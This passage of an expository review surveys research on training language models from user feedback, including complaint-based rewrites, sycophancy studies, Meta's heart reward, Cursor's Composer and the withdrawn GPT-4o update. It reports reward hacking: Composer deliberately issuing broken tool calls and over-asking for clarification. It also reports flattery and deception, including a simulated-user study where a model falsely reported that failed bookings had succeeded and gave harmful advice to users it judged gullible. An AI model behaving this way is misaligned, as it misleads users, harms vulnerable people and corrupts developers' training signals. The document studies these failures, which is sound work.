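Another option is to have a language model write a new answer. For WildFeedback, GPT-4o summarised what the dissatisfied user wanted, such as a shorter and more direct answer. In one version, GPT-4o then wrote an answer to fit, which became the preferred answer in a training pair, with the original as the rejected one. This gave 20,281 pairs. In the other version, the model in training wrote both answers and saw the summary only when writing the preferred one. Because some users want harmful things, Shi and colleagues added an instruction to respond safely, but they acknowledge that this isn't foolproof. Models trained on these pairs usually did somewhat better on standard tests than models trained on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of GPT-4's preferences.

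Jin and colleagues at Meta also trained on pairs of original and rewritten answers, but first used a conventional reward model, trained on other people's judgements, to remove poor prompts and unhelpful rewrites. Training with this filter raised scores by 23.4 points on a test based on real users' preferences and by 17.7 points on standard tests. Without the filter, the gains were only 2.5 and 3.3 points.

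Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use neither labels nor rewritten answers. Their method shows the model the user's next message and measures how this changes the probability of each token in its original answer:

signal = ln [P(token, given the next message) / P(token, without it)]

In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer about whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects. If the objection lowers the probability of the token "water" from 0.6 to 0.15, the signal is ln(0.15/0.6), or about −1.39, and training makes that token less likely in similar situations. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

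The gains were modest. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3 to 51.9 when trained on conversations chosen because they contained feedback, and to 50.7 when trained on random ones. Training on the random conversations slightly lowered its score on difficult mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't separate sincere feedback from manipulation.

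### Does the complaint improve the answer?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a user's complaint helps a model write a better answer. For prompts that had led to complaints, they had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers, one based on the prompt, the old answer and the complaint, and the other on the prompt alone. A reward model then chose between them. On LMSYS, it chose the answer written with the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint too, and 19% when it wasn't. On WildChat, the figures were 44% and 9%.

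The researchers also trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on new answers of both kinds. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, whose questions are more complex and about five times as long. The table shows the results for WildChat data.

| Training answers | MT-Bench (Vicuna) | MT-Bench (Mistral) | WildBench (Vicuna) | WildBench (Mistral) |
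|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts, prompt only | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Prompts with complaints, prompt only | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Prompts with complaints, complaint included | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the complex ones. With LMSYS data, it also worsened results on the complex questions, but it improved results on the short ones only for Vicuna.

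One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. An example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues shows how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. If the developer trains the model on the original request paired with a vegan recipe, the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who only asked for pasta.

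Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest, and that automated judges fail to detect the improvement. They used a language model to remove complaints that reflected personal taste, which left about 48% of them. For 1,000 of the remaining cases, a larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a smaller one (Qwen3-8B) each revised the original answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. An automated checker that was given the complaint decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. A separate automated judge, which wasn't given the complaint, chose the better revision.

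| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the problem with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Fixed the problem without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint | 33% | 35% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without it | 55% | 52% |

In cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, according to the checker, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

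The researchers also ran a more controlled test by inserting errors into good answers, for example by changing a condition from true to false. When the error was the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the correct one at least 96% of the time. But when only one of two revisions by the larger model had fixed the error, the judge chose that revision just 55% of the time. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which probably affected the judge's choices. Shi and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4o often preferred answers that didn't reflect the user's wishes until it was given a checklist of those wishes.

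### What the two studies disagree about

Both studies found that an automated scorer that can't see the user's complaint tends to prefer the answer written without it. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that complaints don't reliably improve answers, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues attributed it to the scorer.

Jin and colleagues' results give the second view some support, because the benefit of using feedback was much clearer when the judge had a summary of each user's preferences. They also trained a model on rewrites made without the user's feedback. With the summary, the model trained with feedback scored 52.0 and the one trained without it scored 46.3. On AlpacaEval, where the judge had no information about the user, the two models scored 35.2 and 34.7.

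But the judge's inability to see the complaint doesn't explain everything. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, answers written with the complaint won slightly less than half the time even when the reward model could see it. Their WildBench test used new questions, so there were no complaints for the judge to miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but didn't train a model on them, and a revision that fixes one user's problem can still be a poor training example for everyone else.

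The evidence from real conversations also depends on the automated checker. Its agreement with human annotation, measured by kappa, was 0.81 for the inserted errors but only 0.24 for 63 real cases. If a person and the checker each said that 80% of revisions fixed the problem, for example, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 76% of cases, compared with 68% by chance. The person would confirm only about four in ten of the checker's "not fixed" verdicts.

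That weakens the finding that the judge chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time, because each of those cases depends on a "not fixed" verdict about the other revision. If many of those verdicts were wrong, the judge may often have been choosing between two adequate answers. These errors are less of a problem for the gap between 89% and 70%, since random errors by the checker would usually make it look smaller. However, the checker might favour revisions that visibly respond to the complaint, even if the complaint was mistaken. The test with inserted errors avoids most of these problems, so it is better evidence that judges overlook real fixes. How often they do so in ordinary conversations remains uncertain.

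Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, offer a way to reconcile the two results. They used a language model to split the feedback in WildReward's data into separate points and sort them. About 19% of the points identified something any good answer would need, 43% were optional refinements, and 38% gave no usable direction. For example, leaving the cooking time out of a pasta recipe is a fault for every user, while a request for a vegan version is an optional refinement. Their method trains the model's default behaviour only on the faults, and a separate component learns when a refinement applies. Training the default behaviour on both faults and refinements lowered an AlpacaEval score from 66.4 to 64.6.

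In the same study, real complaints were harder to use than simulated ones. Another language model judged the first feedback relevant, specific and clear enough to act on in 97% of tasks with simulated users, but in only 50% of tasks with real ones. Experiments with simulated complaints therefore probably overstate what a developer would gain from real conversations.

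## Does a satisfied user mean a correct answer?

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether the sales forecast in their business plan is realistic. The assistant praises the forecast, and the user taps thumbs-up. A week later an accountant points out that it counts some customers twice, and the user wishes the assistant had noticed.

A developer could train a reward model to predict any of three things about this response. The first is the user's satisfaction, which was high when they tapped thumbs-up. The second is the user's considered judgement, or what they would think of the response after checking it, and this was low. The third is correctness or, for advice with no single right answer, whether the response helped the user. Considered judgement is usually closer to correctness than satisfaction is, but a user can check a response and still misjudge it.

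Researchers can measure satisfaction and considered judgement separately. The questionnaire in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) records people's impressions of a chatbot twice, first after they read one of its conversations and again after they are told whether its answer was correct. Product logs usually contain only the first impression.

### What a perfect correction recovers

Suppose 20,000 users ask whether they can claim a family holiday as a business expense, and the correct answer is no. Half of them get an agreeable wrong answer, which 80% of readers like. The other half get the correct answer, which 60% of readers like. The wrong answer happens to appear lower on the screen, where only half of users read it.

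| | Agreeable and wrong | Unwelcome and right |
|---|---|---|
| Users who receive it | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who read it | 50% | 100% |
| Share of readers who approve | 80% | 60% |
| Share of approving readers who tap thumbs-up | 2% | 2% |
| Thumbs-up in the log | 80 | 120 |
| After inverse propensity scoring | 80 / (0.5 × 0.02) = 8,000 | 120 / (1 × 0.02) = 6,000 |

The correct answer ranks first in the raw counts only because fewer people read the wrong one. Inverse propensity scoring with perfect propensities corrects for this difference and ranks the wrong answer first. The method works as intended here, since 8,000 users would have approved of the wrong answer if everyone had read it, but it estimates approval rather than correctness.

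Whether approval is a useful guide depends on how users react to right and wrong answers. If *a* is the share of users who approve of a correct answer and *w* is the share who approve of a wrong one, then

approval rate = *w* + (*a* − *w*) × P(correct)

If *a* is larger than *w*, more accurate responses get more approval. If the two are equal, approval is unrelated to accuracy, and if *w* is larger, approval falls as accuracy rises. The developer can't tell which case applies from a log of approvals alone, and also needs some responses that somebody has checked for accuracy.

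### Do people prefer agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people prefer responses that agree with them. They used 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons by Anthropic's crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and the researchers used a regression to predict the worker's choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But the workers also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

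"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" compared two responses to each of 266 common misconceptions, one that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. Crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 chose the agreeing response for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, it chose the agreeing response 95% of the time.

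The researchers had picked each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts, so everyday flattery would probably be preferred less often. But the crowdworkers were judging other people's misconceptions, and a user who holds a misconception may be harder to persuade that it is wrong.

A response that agrees with the user is often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

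| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested claims about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and part of it is a preference for answers that agree with correct claims. Chatbot Arena is an exception, and its data most resembles product feedback because visitors judge answers to their own prompts. Their preference for agreement was strongest when their claims about morals or relationships were wrong. It was also higher for high-stakes claims (16.3%) than for low-stakes ones (7.8%).

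*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because the fault lies in asking people which response is better. The Community Alignment results suggest this is too pessimistic. Its annotators, who came from five countries, slightly preferred responses that didn't endorse invalid moral claims. But the three datasets contain different prompts and responses, so the annotators may not explain all of the difference in results.

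Comparisons like these can't prove that agreement causes approval, since agreeable responses may differ in other ways. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by randomly assigning people to flattering or critical advice. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

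Participants rated the flattering advice 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return for more. In the live chats about real conflicts, flattered participants also felt 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of that flattery may have been deserved, but the imagined disputes don't have this uncertainty.

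One of the experiments also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, which made no significant difference to the quality ratings. Adding a term for tone to the reward model, as Arena does for its rankings, therefore wouldn't remove the advantage that replies get from taking the user's side. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as objective or fair, so many of them probably didn't realise they were rewarding flattery.

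### How users rated harmful conversations

Participants in an experiment may behave differently from people with a real problem. Sharma and colleagues' 2026 study of Claude, which supplied the half a million rated conversations discussed earlier, also examined the ratings. A language model flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's theory that other people were persecuting the user. In others, it wrote all of a user's messages to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying.

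In all three categories, the flagged conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. Anthropic estimates that only about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations have the potential for severe distortion, so a reward model could get all of these wrong and its overall accuracy would hardly change.

The researchers also looked at cases in which the harm seemed to have already happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Their conversations received much lower ratings than average, partly because the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to find these cases. Other users had come to believe false things, including elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still held the beliefs, and their conversations received above-average ratings.

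These ratings don't show that users would have disliked a more careful answer, because the log doesn't include the same people's ratings of one. People who come for reassurance may also give higher ratings in general. But if users had found the conversations harmful, they would probably have rated them lower.

Anthropic's own reward model was less biased than the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses of this kind, generated 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. This didn't change the share of harmful responses much. Training the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses had apparently kept it from favouring the harmful ones, but hadn't made it select against them.

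### Can careful raters tell?

Most people who tap thumbs-up aren't trying to verify the answer, but the raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) were. For that study, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, paying more for accurate judgements. The 35 raters of the reading task had three minutes per question. The ten programming students who rated the programs had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

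| Task and source of reward | Change in approval after training | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote.

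However, the reading experiment had serious flaws. In a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model hadn't received the passages at all, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. They repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, with the full passages and a newer model. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking.

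They did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the programming experiment, but they found that about a third of the programming problems were also cut short. The original figures therefore probably exaggerate how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. When a model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, giving that answer is a good way to earn approval. But some real situations resemble the flawed conditions. If a user asks about a rash without describing it well, the assistant lacks the facts it needs and the user can't check the reply, so a confident guess may earn the most approval.

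### How training amplifies a small preference

A weak preference for agreement can still have a large effect on the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the policy either agrees or corrects it. If all the agreeing responses are equally popular, and so are all the corrections, the result simplifies to

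odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (*v* / (1 − *v*))^*β*

Here *v* is the share of comparisons that the agreeing response wins, and *β* is how heavily training weights the reward relative to the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), and people prefer the agreeing response in 60% of comparisons (*v* = 0.6). Each unit of *β* then multiplies the odds by 1.5. The trained model agrees 27% of the time when *β* is 1 and 65% of the time when *β* is 5, even though the reward model has learned people's preferences perfectly.

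Stronger training can also make a model more honest. If people prefer the agreeing response in 40% of comparisons, a *β* of 5 reduces agreement from 20% to about 3%. The starting model also matters, because one that agrees 1% of the time would reach only 7% in the first example.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or wrongly challenges a reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

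They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, because a user who holds a false belief is likely to favour answers that share it. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, it would be a problem for product feedback, which nearly always comes from the person who asked. The results for invalid moral claims in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study fit this idea, but the overall results don't, since crowdworkers in HH-RLHF preferred agreement slightly more than Chatbot Arena's visitors did.

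Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps the trained model from agreeing more often than the starting model. In the example with 60% preference, this penalty is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. But to apply it, the developer has to know which claims are false, and user feedback doesn't provide that information.

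*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tries to avoid this by splitting the reward model's internal representation of a response in two. One part contains what explains people's judgements, and the other contains irrelevant attributes such as length or agreement with the user. Only the first part affects the score. The paper reports better results on mathematics and dialogue. But Cheng and colleagues' experiments indicate that taking the user's side causes higher ratings, so a method that keeps whatever causes approval would keep agreement too, unless the developer decides that it shouldn't count.

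### When does approval track correctness?

Users have some advantages over other judges. They know what they were trying to do, while paid raters have to guess and sometimes guess wrong, as the search editors did with "adobe". Users can also test an answer by running the script or cooking from the recipe, and they sometimes know more about the subject than any annotator would. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users' complaints can reveal faults that language models miss.

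In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar subjects. But people can't report errors they never noticed, and an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) suggests that they often miss them. Participants answered questions with help from an assistant that was sometimes wrong. They got 67% of the questions right when the assistant's answer was correct and 25% when it was incorrect.

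Their behaviour was misleading too. After an incorrect answer, participants were slightly more confident, asked follow-up questions less often (29% of the time against 34%) and spent less time on the question (63 seconds against 71). A reward model that treated follow-up questions as a sign of a bad answer would have learned to prefer the wrong answers. This may be because, as the paper mentions, the wrong answers matched what participants already believed. If so, user feedback would be less misleading on questions without a tempting wrong answer.

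The formula with *a* and *w* helps to sort tasks. The table uses invented approval rates for right and wrong answers, and its last two columns compare an assistant that is right 70% of the time with one that is right 50% of the time.

| Request | Approve if right (*a*) | Approve if wrong (*w*) | Approval of the 70% assistant | Approval of the 50% assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script the user runs at once | 90% | 20% | 69% | 55% |
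| A historical date nobody looks up | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A verdict on the user's own behaviour | 60% | 80% | 66% | 70% |

Approval is most trustworthy for tasks like the script, where the user can check the result quickly and has no emotional stake in it. Unit conversions, spreadsheet formulas and directions to a setting in a menu are similar. Approval is least trustworthy when people want a particular answer, as they often do about their relationships, writing or health. The same is true of refusals, since users complain about justified ones.

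Even when a result can be checked, users must see it before reacting for their feedback to reflect it. *GAUGE* (2026) examined AI agents on a set of customer-service tasks with simulated customers, where a program can verify whether the agent did what it should. Three people rated 150 of the transcripts. Their satisfaction ratings had a correlation of −0.15 with success, so they were almost no use for telling successes from failures. Ratings of clarity and helpfulness were no better. The raters largely agreed with one another, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. They couldn't tell from a pleasant conversation whether the agent had done the job. A real customer might be equally pleased at first and discover the failure only later, such as when a refund doesn't arrive.

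### Do later signals help?

If users react too early, a company could wait before measuring their response. A code editor can record whether a suggestion is still in the file a week after the programmer accepted it. Suppose programmers accept 100 suggestions, of which 70 are correct, and after a week they have kept 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the faulty ones. That leaves 63 correct suggestions and 12 faulty ones, so 84% of the remaining suggestions are correct, up from 70% of those accepted. Survival is therefore a better label than acceptance, but it still mislabels 19 of the 100 suggestions, because programmers kept 12 faulty ones and removed 7 correct ones. Programmers delete good code when their plans change, and bad code can survive for months in a part of the program that nobody runs.

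Developers of other products can ask users again later. *RLHS* (2025) tested this idea by having raters judge a recommendation after seeing its simulated outcome. Models trained on this hindsight feedback scored lower on immediate satisfaction than models trained in the usual way, but higher on hindsight ratings and on how much they helped users, who also regretted fewer of their decisions. Real consequences are slower and messier than simulated ones, but the result supports separating satisfaction from considered judgement.

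A delayed signal helps if it depends on what happened when the user acted on the response, as when code breaks or a refund never arrives. Delay alone doesn't make a signal more reliable. Return visits a week later are also a delayed signal, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them. OpenAI included thumbs ratings in the reward for the ChatGPT update that it withdrew for sycophancy in April 2025, and rewarding return visits might have encouraged sycophancy too.

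Many responses have no such test. The Claude users who adopted conspiracy theories had already acted on them, in some cases with serious consequences, and most still approved. A user who receives a wrong date for a battle may never find out. Even users who see how an answer turned out may not report it, because someone whose cake collapsed has little reason to reopen an old chat. Silence is therefore ambiguous, just as a search that ends without a click may have succeeded ("good abandonment") or failed. Late reports will come disproportionately from people with a reason to return, so they need the same corrections for selection bias as any other rating.

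## What has happened when models were trained on user feedback?

Companies that trained models on user feedback usually got more of the feedback they trained for. Users of Meta's assistant left more hearts, and programmers accepted a larger share of Cursor's suggestions. But several of the models also developed behaviors that made them worse, and OpenAI had to withdraw one of its models within days.

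### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's experiment with hearts has the clearest figures, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of the same model that differed only in the weight given to the heart reward. All three were also trained with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). The researchers assigned users to the versions at random, and each version received at least a million prompts.

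| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Unsafe responses in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals in a separate test | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Hearts are so rare that the gains are somewhat uncertain even with a million prompts. The smaller gain could be anywhere from 1% to 19%, and the larger from 19% to 37%.

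Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. The differences between scores are more informative. Since the helpfulness reward model is a Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the original version's response to that of the most heavily trained version in roughly 56% of comparisons. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 52%.

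The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their responses barely changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. They also tended to end conversations early, because users often leave a heart as they say goodbye. When one user greeted the assistant, the version with a weight of 0.1 replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

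Han and colleagues tried to stop the heart reward model from penalising valid refusals by using a small safety classifier to remove the examples responsible. This hardly helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. It mostly did, although unsafe responses still rose by more than a percentage point. To address the goodbyes, they suggest counting the heart reward only when a response already scores well on helpfulness, so that a goodbye would earn credit at the end of a chat but not in the middle.

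### What a correlation of 0.95 means

Han and colleagues also tested whether their reward model could predict how many hearts a new model would get. They used it to score ten earlier models' responses to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each model's average score with the change in hearts when Meta tried that model on users. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could use the reward model to predict whether a model would get fewer hearts before releasing it.

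The test compared predicted hearts with actual hearts, so it doesn't show that hearts measure quality. Suppose ten models differ in cheerfulness and accuracy, and users give hearts only for cheerfulness. A reward model that recognises cheerfulness would predict the hearts almost perfectly, even if the most cheerful models were the least accurate. Meta's reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and the researchers considered it useful mainly for tone.

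The ten models also had no training on hearts, so training hadn't pushed their responses toward exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Predictions that work for such models may fail for a model trained to score highly. In Meta's experiment, the average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33% in the two trained versions, somewhat more than the real increases of 9.7% and 28%. The differences are within the margin of error, so the predictions may have remained accurate. But even accurate predictions wouldn't have prevented the needless goodbyes, which could attract hearts while making the conversation worse.

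### Different signals from the same logs

The choice of signal can matter a great deal. Pang and colleagues compared several signals using logs of 3.1 million messages sent by BlenderBot, Meta's experimental social chatbot, from August 2022 to January 2023. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict which messages would produce it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible replies to each user message, and the classifier picked one.

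Crowdworkers compared these replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for unwanted traits. The net preference in the table is the percentage of comparisons the new replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| Signal used to pick replies | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
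| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user's reply is positive and has at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The user's reply is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that would bring joy halved the share of controversial messages, from 17% to 8.5%. The percentages come in half-point steps, which suggests that each is based on about 200 replies. If so, this fall probably isn't due to chance, but the rise from 17% to 24.5% could be.

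Crowdworkers liked the replies chosen to draw long answers from users best, although more of these replies were unfriendly, perhaps because angry users write long answers too. The joy signal avoids this problem, but Pang and colleagues point out that fewer controversial messages could mean less discussion of serious matters, such as social injustice. A chatbot that picks replies to make people happy might also change the subject when someone wants to talk about a bad day.

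BlenderBot's weights never changed in this study. Picking one reply out of 20 was enough to produce these differences.

### Accepted suggestions and broken tool calls

Cursor trained a new version of Tab, its code-completion model, using rewards based on whether programmers accepted or rejected suggestions. According to Jackson and colleagues, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

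These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. In the same amount of work, the new model would make 79, and programmers would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Almost all of the improvement came from making fewer unwanted suggestions. That was the purpose of the reward, and it is useful because unwanted suggestions are distracting. But the acceptance rate can't show whether the accepted code was any better.

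Tab's training method needs feedback on the current version of the model, because feedback on an older version no longer describes what the new one does. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions to it and starts the next training step within about two hours.

In 2026, Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code on request. The reward was based partly on Composer's edits and how users responded. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions. In an A/B test, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Both results also measure users' reactions, so they don't show whether the code contained fewer bugs.

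Composer also found two ways to exploit the reward. One involved tool calls, the formatted instructions it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue broken ones on purpose on tasks where it was likely to fail.

A likely explanation is that training made failed attempts less probable but not broken tool calls, because examples with broken calls were discarded. As failed attempts became rarer, broken calls replaced them. The discarded examples were a form of missing feedback, but here the model's own outputs determined which feedback was missing. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

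Composer's other exploit was to ask users for clarification instead of making risky edits, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. Some questions are helpful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits started to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the edits and changed the reward. Tab's reward is similar in that showing nothing scores zero. This works for Tab because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion, whereas a Composer user has asked for an edit.

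Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for reward hacking to succeed when real users provide the feedback. A user who wants working code will object to a broken tool call, so the exploit acts as a bug report. This is true of faults that users notice quickly. But Composer typically got its feedback within an hour, so a security hole that nobody finds for a year wouldn't produce a complaint in time.

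### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the day after that it began restoring an earlier version.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the resulting increase.

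To see how this could happen, take an invented example in which the main reward scores an honest reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.2 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the honest reply 0.3 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply 0.1 points ahead, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. OpenAI didn't publish the actual reward weights or the results of training without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

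The company's pre-release tests did not stop the release. The automated tests looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it mostly measured again whether users liked the model, which they did. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

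Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite than OpenAI about the cause. They write that the company's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the ratings can't be the whole explanation, because the March version that OpenAI restored predated the update that introduced the additional reward, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described that version, among others, as too sycophantic. The ratings may have made an existing problem worse.

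OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, rather than whether users liked an answer in the moment. It didn't say whether thumbs ratings were still part of the reward.

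OpenAI trained GPT-5, released the same month, to be less sycophantic. It scored responses in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to the model's system card (OpenAI's report on its testing), quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. Some users found the new model cold. By October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the model wasn't connecting with users, and the company had set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

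### Simulated users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how bad the results of training on user feedback could get. They couldn't ethically test this on real people, so they had language models play the users and rate the responses. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on these ratings and repeated the process for several rounds.

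At first, all the simulated users were willing to reward harmful replies. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted to hear that these were fine. It learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking system had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned one. It also learned to agree with extreme political views. The original model had been trained for safety and rarely did most of these things, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

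Most real users wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers reduced the share of users who would to 2% in the therapy conversations. The model still learned to give those users harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. It identified them from background information about each user, which often hinted at whether the person was gullible or independent. The model behaved the same way when the researchers removed the direct hints.

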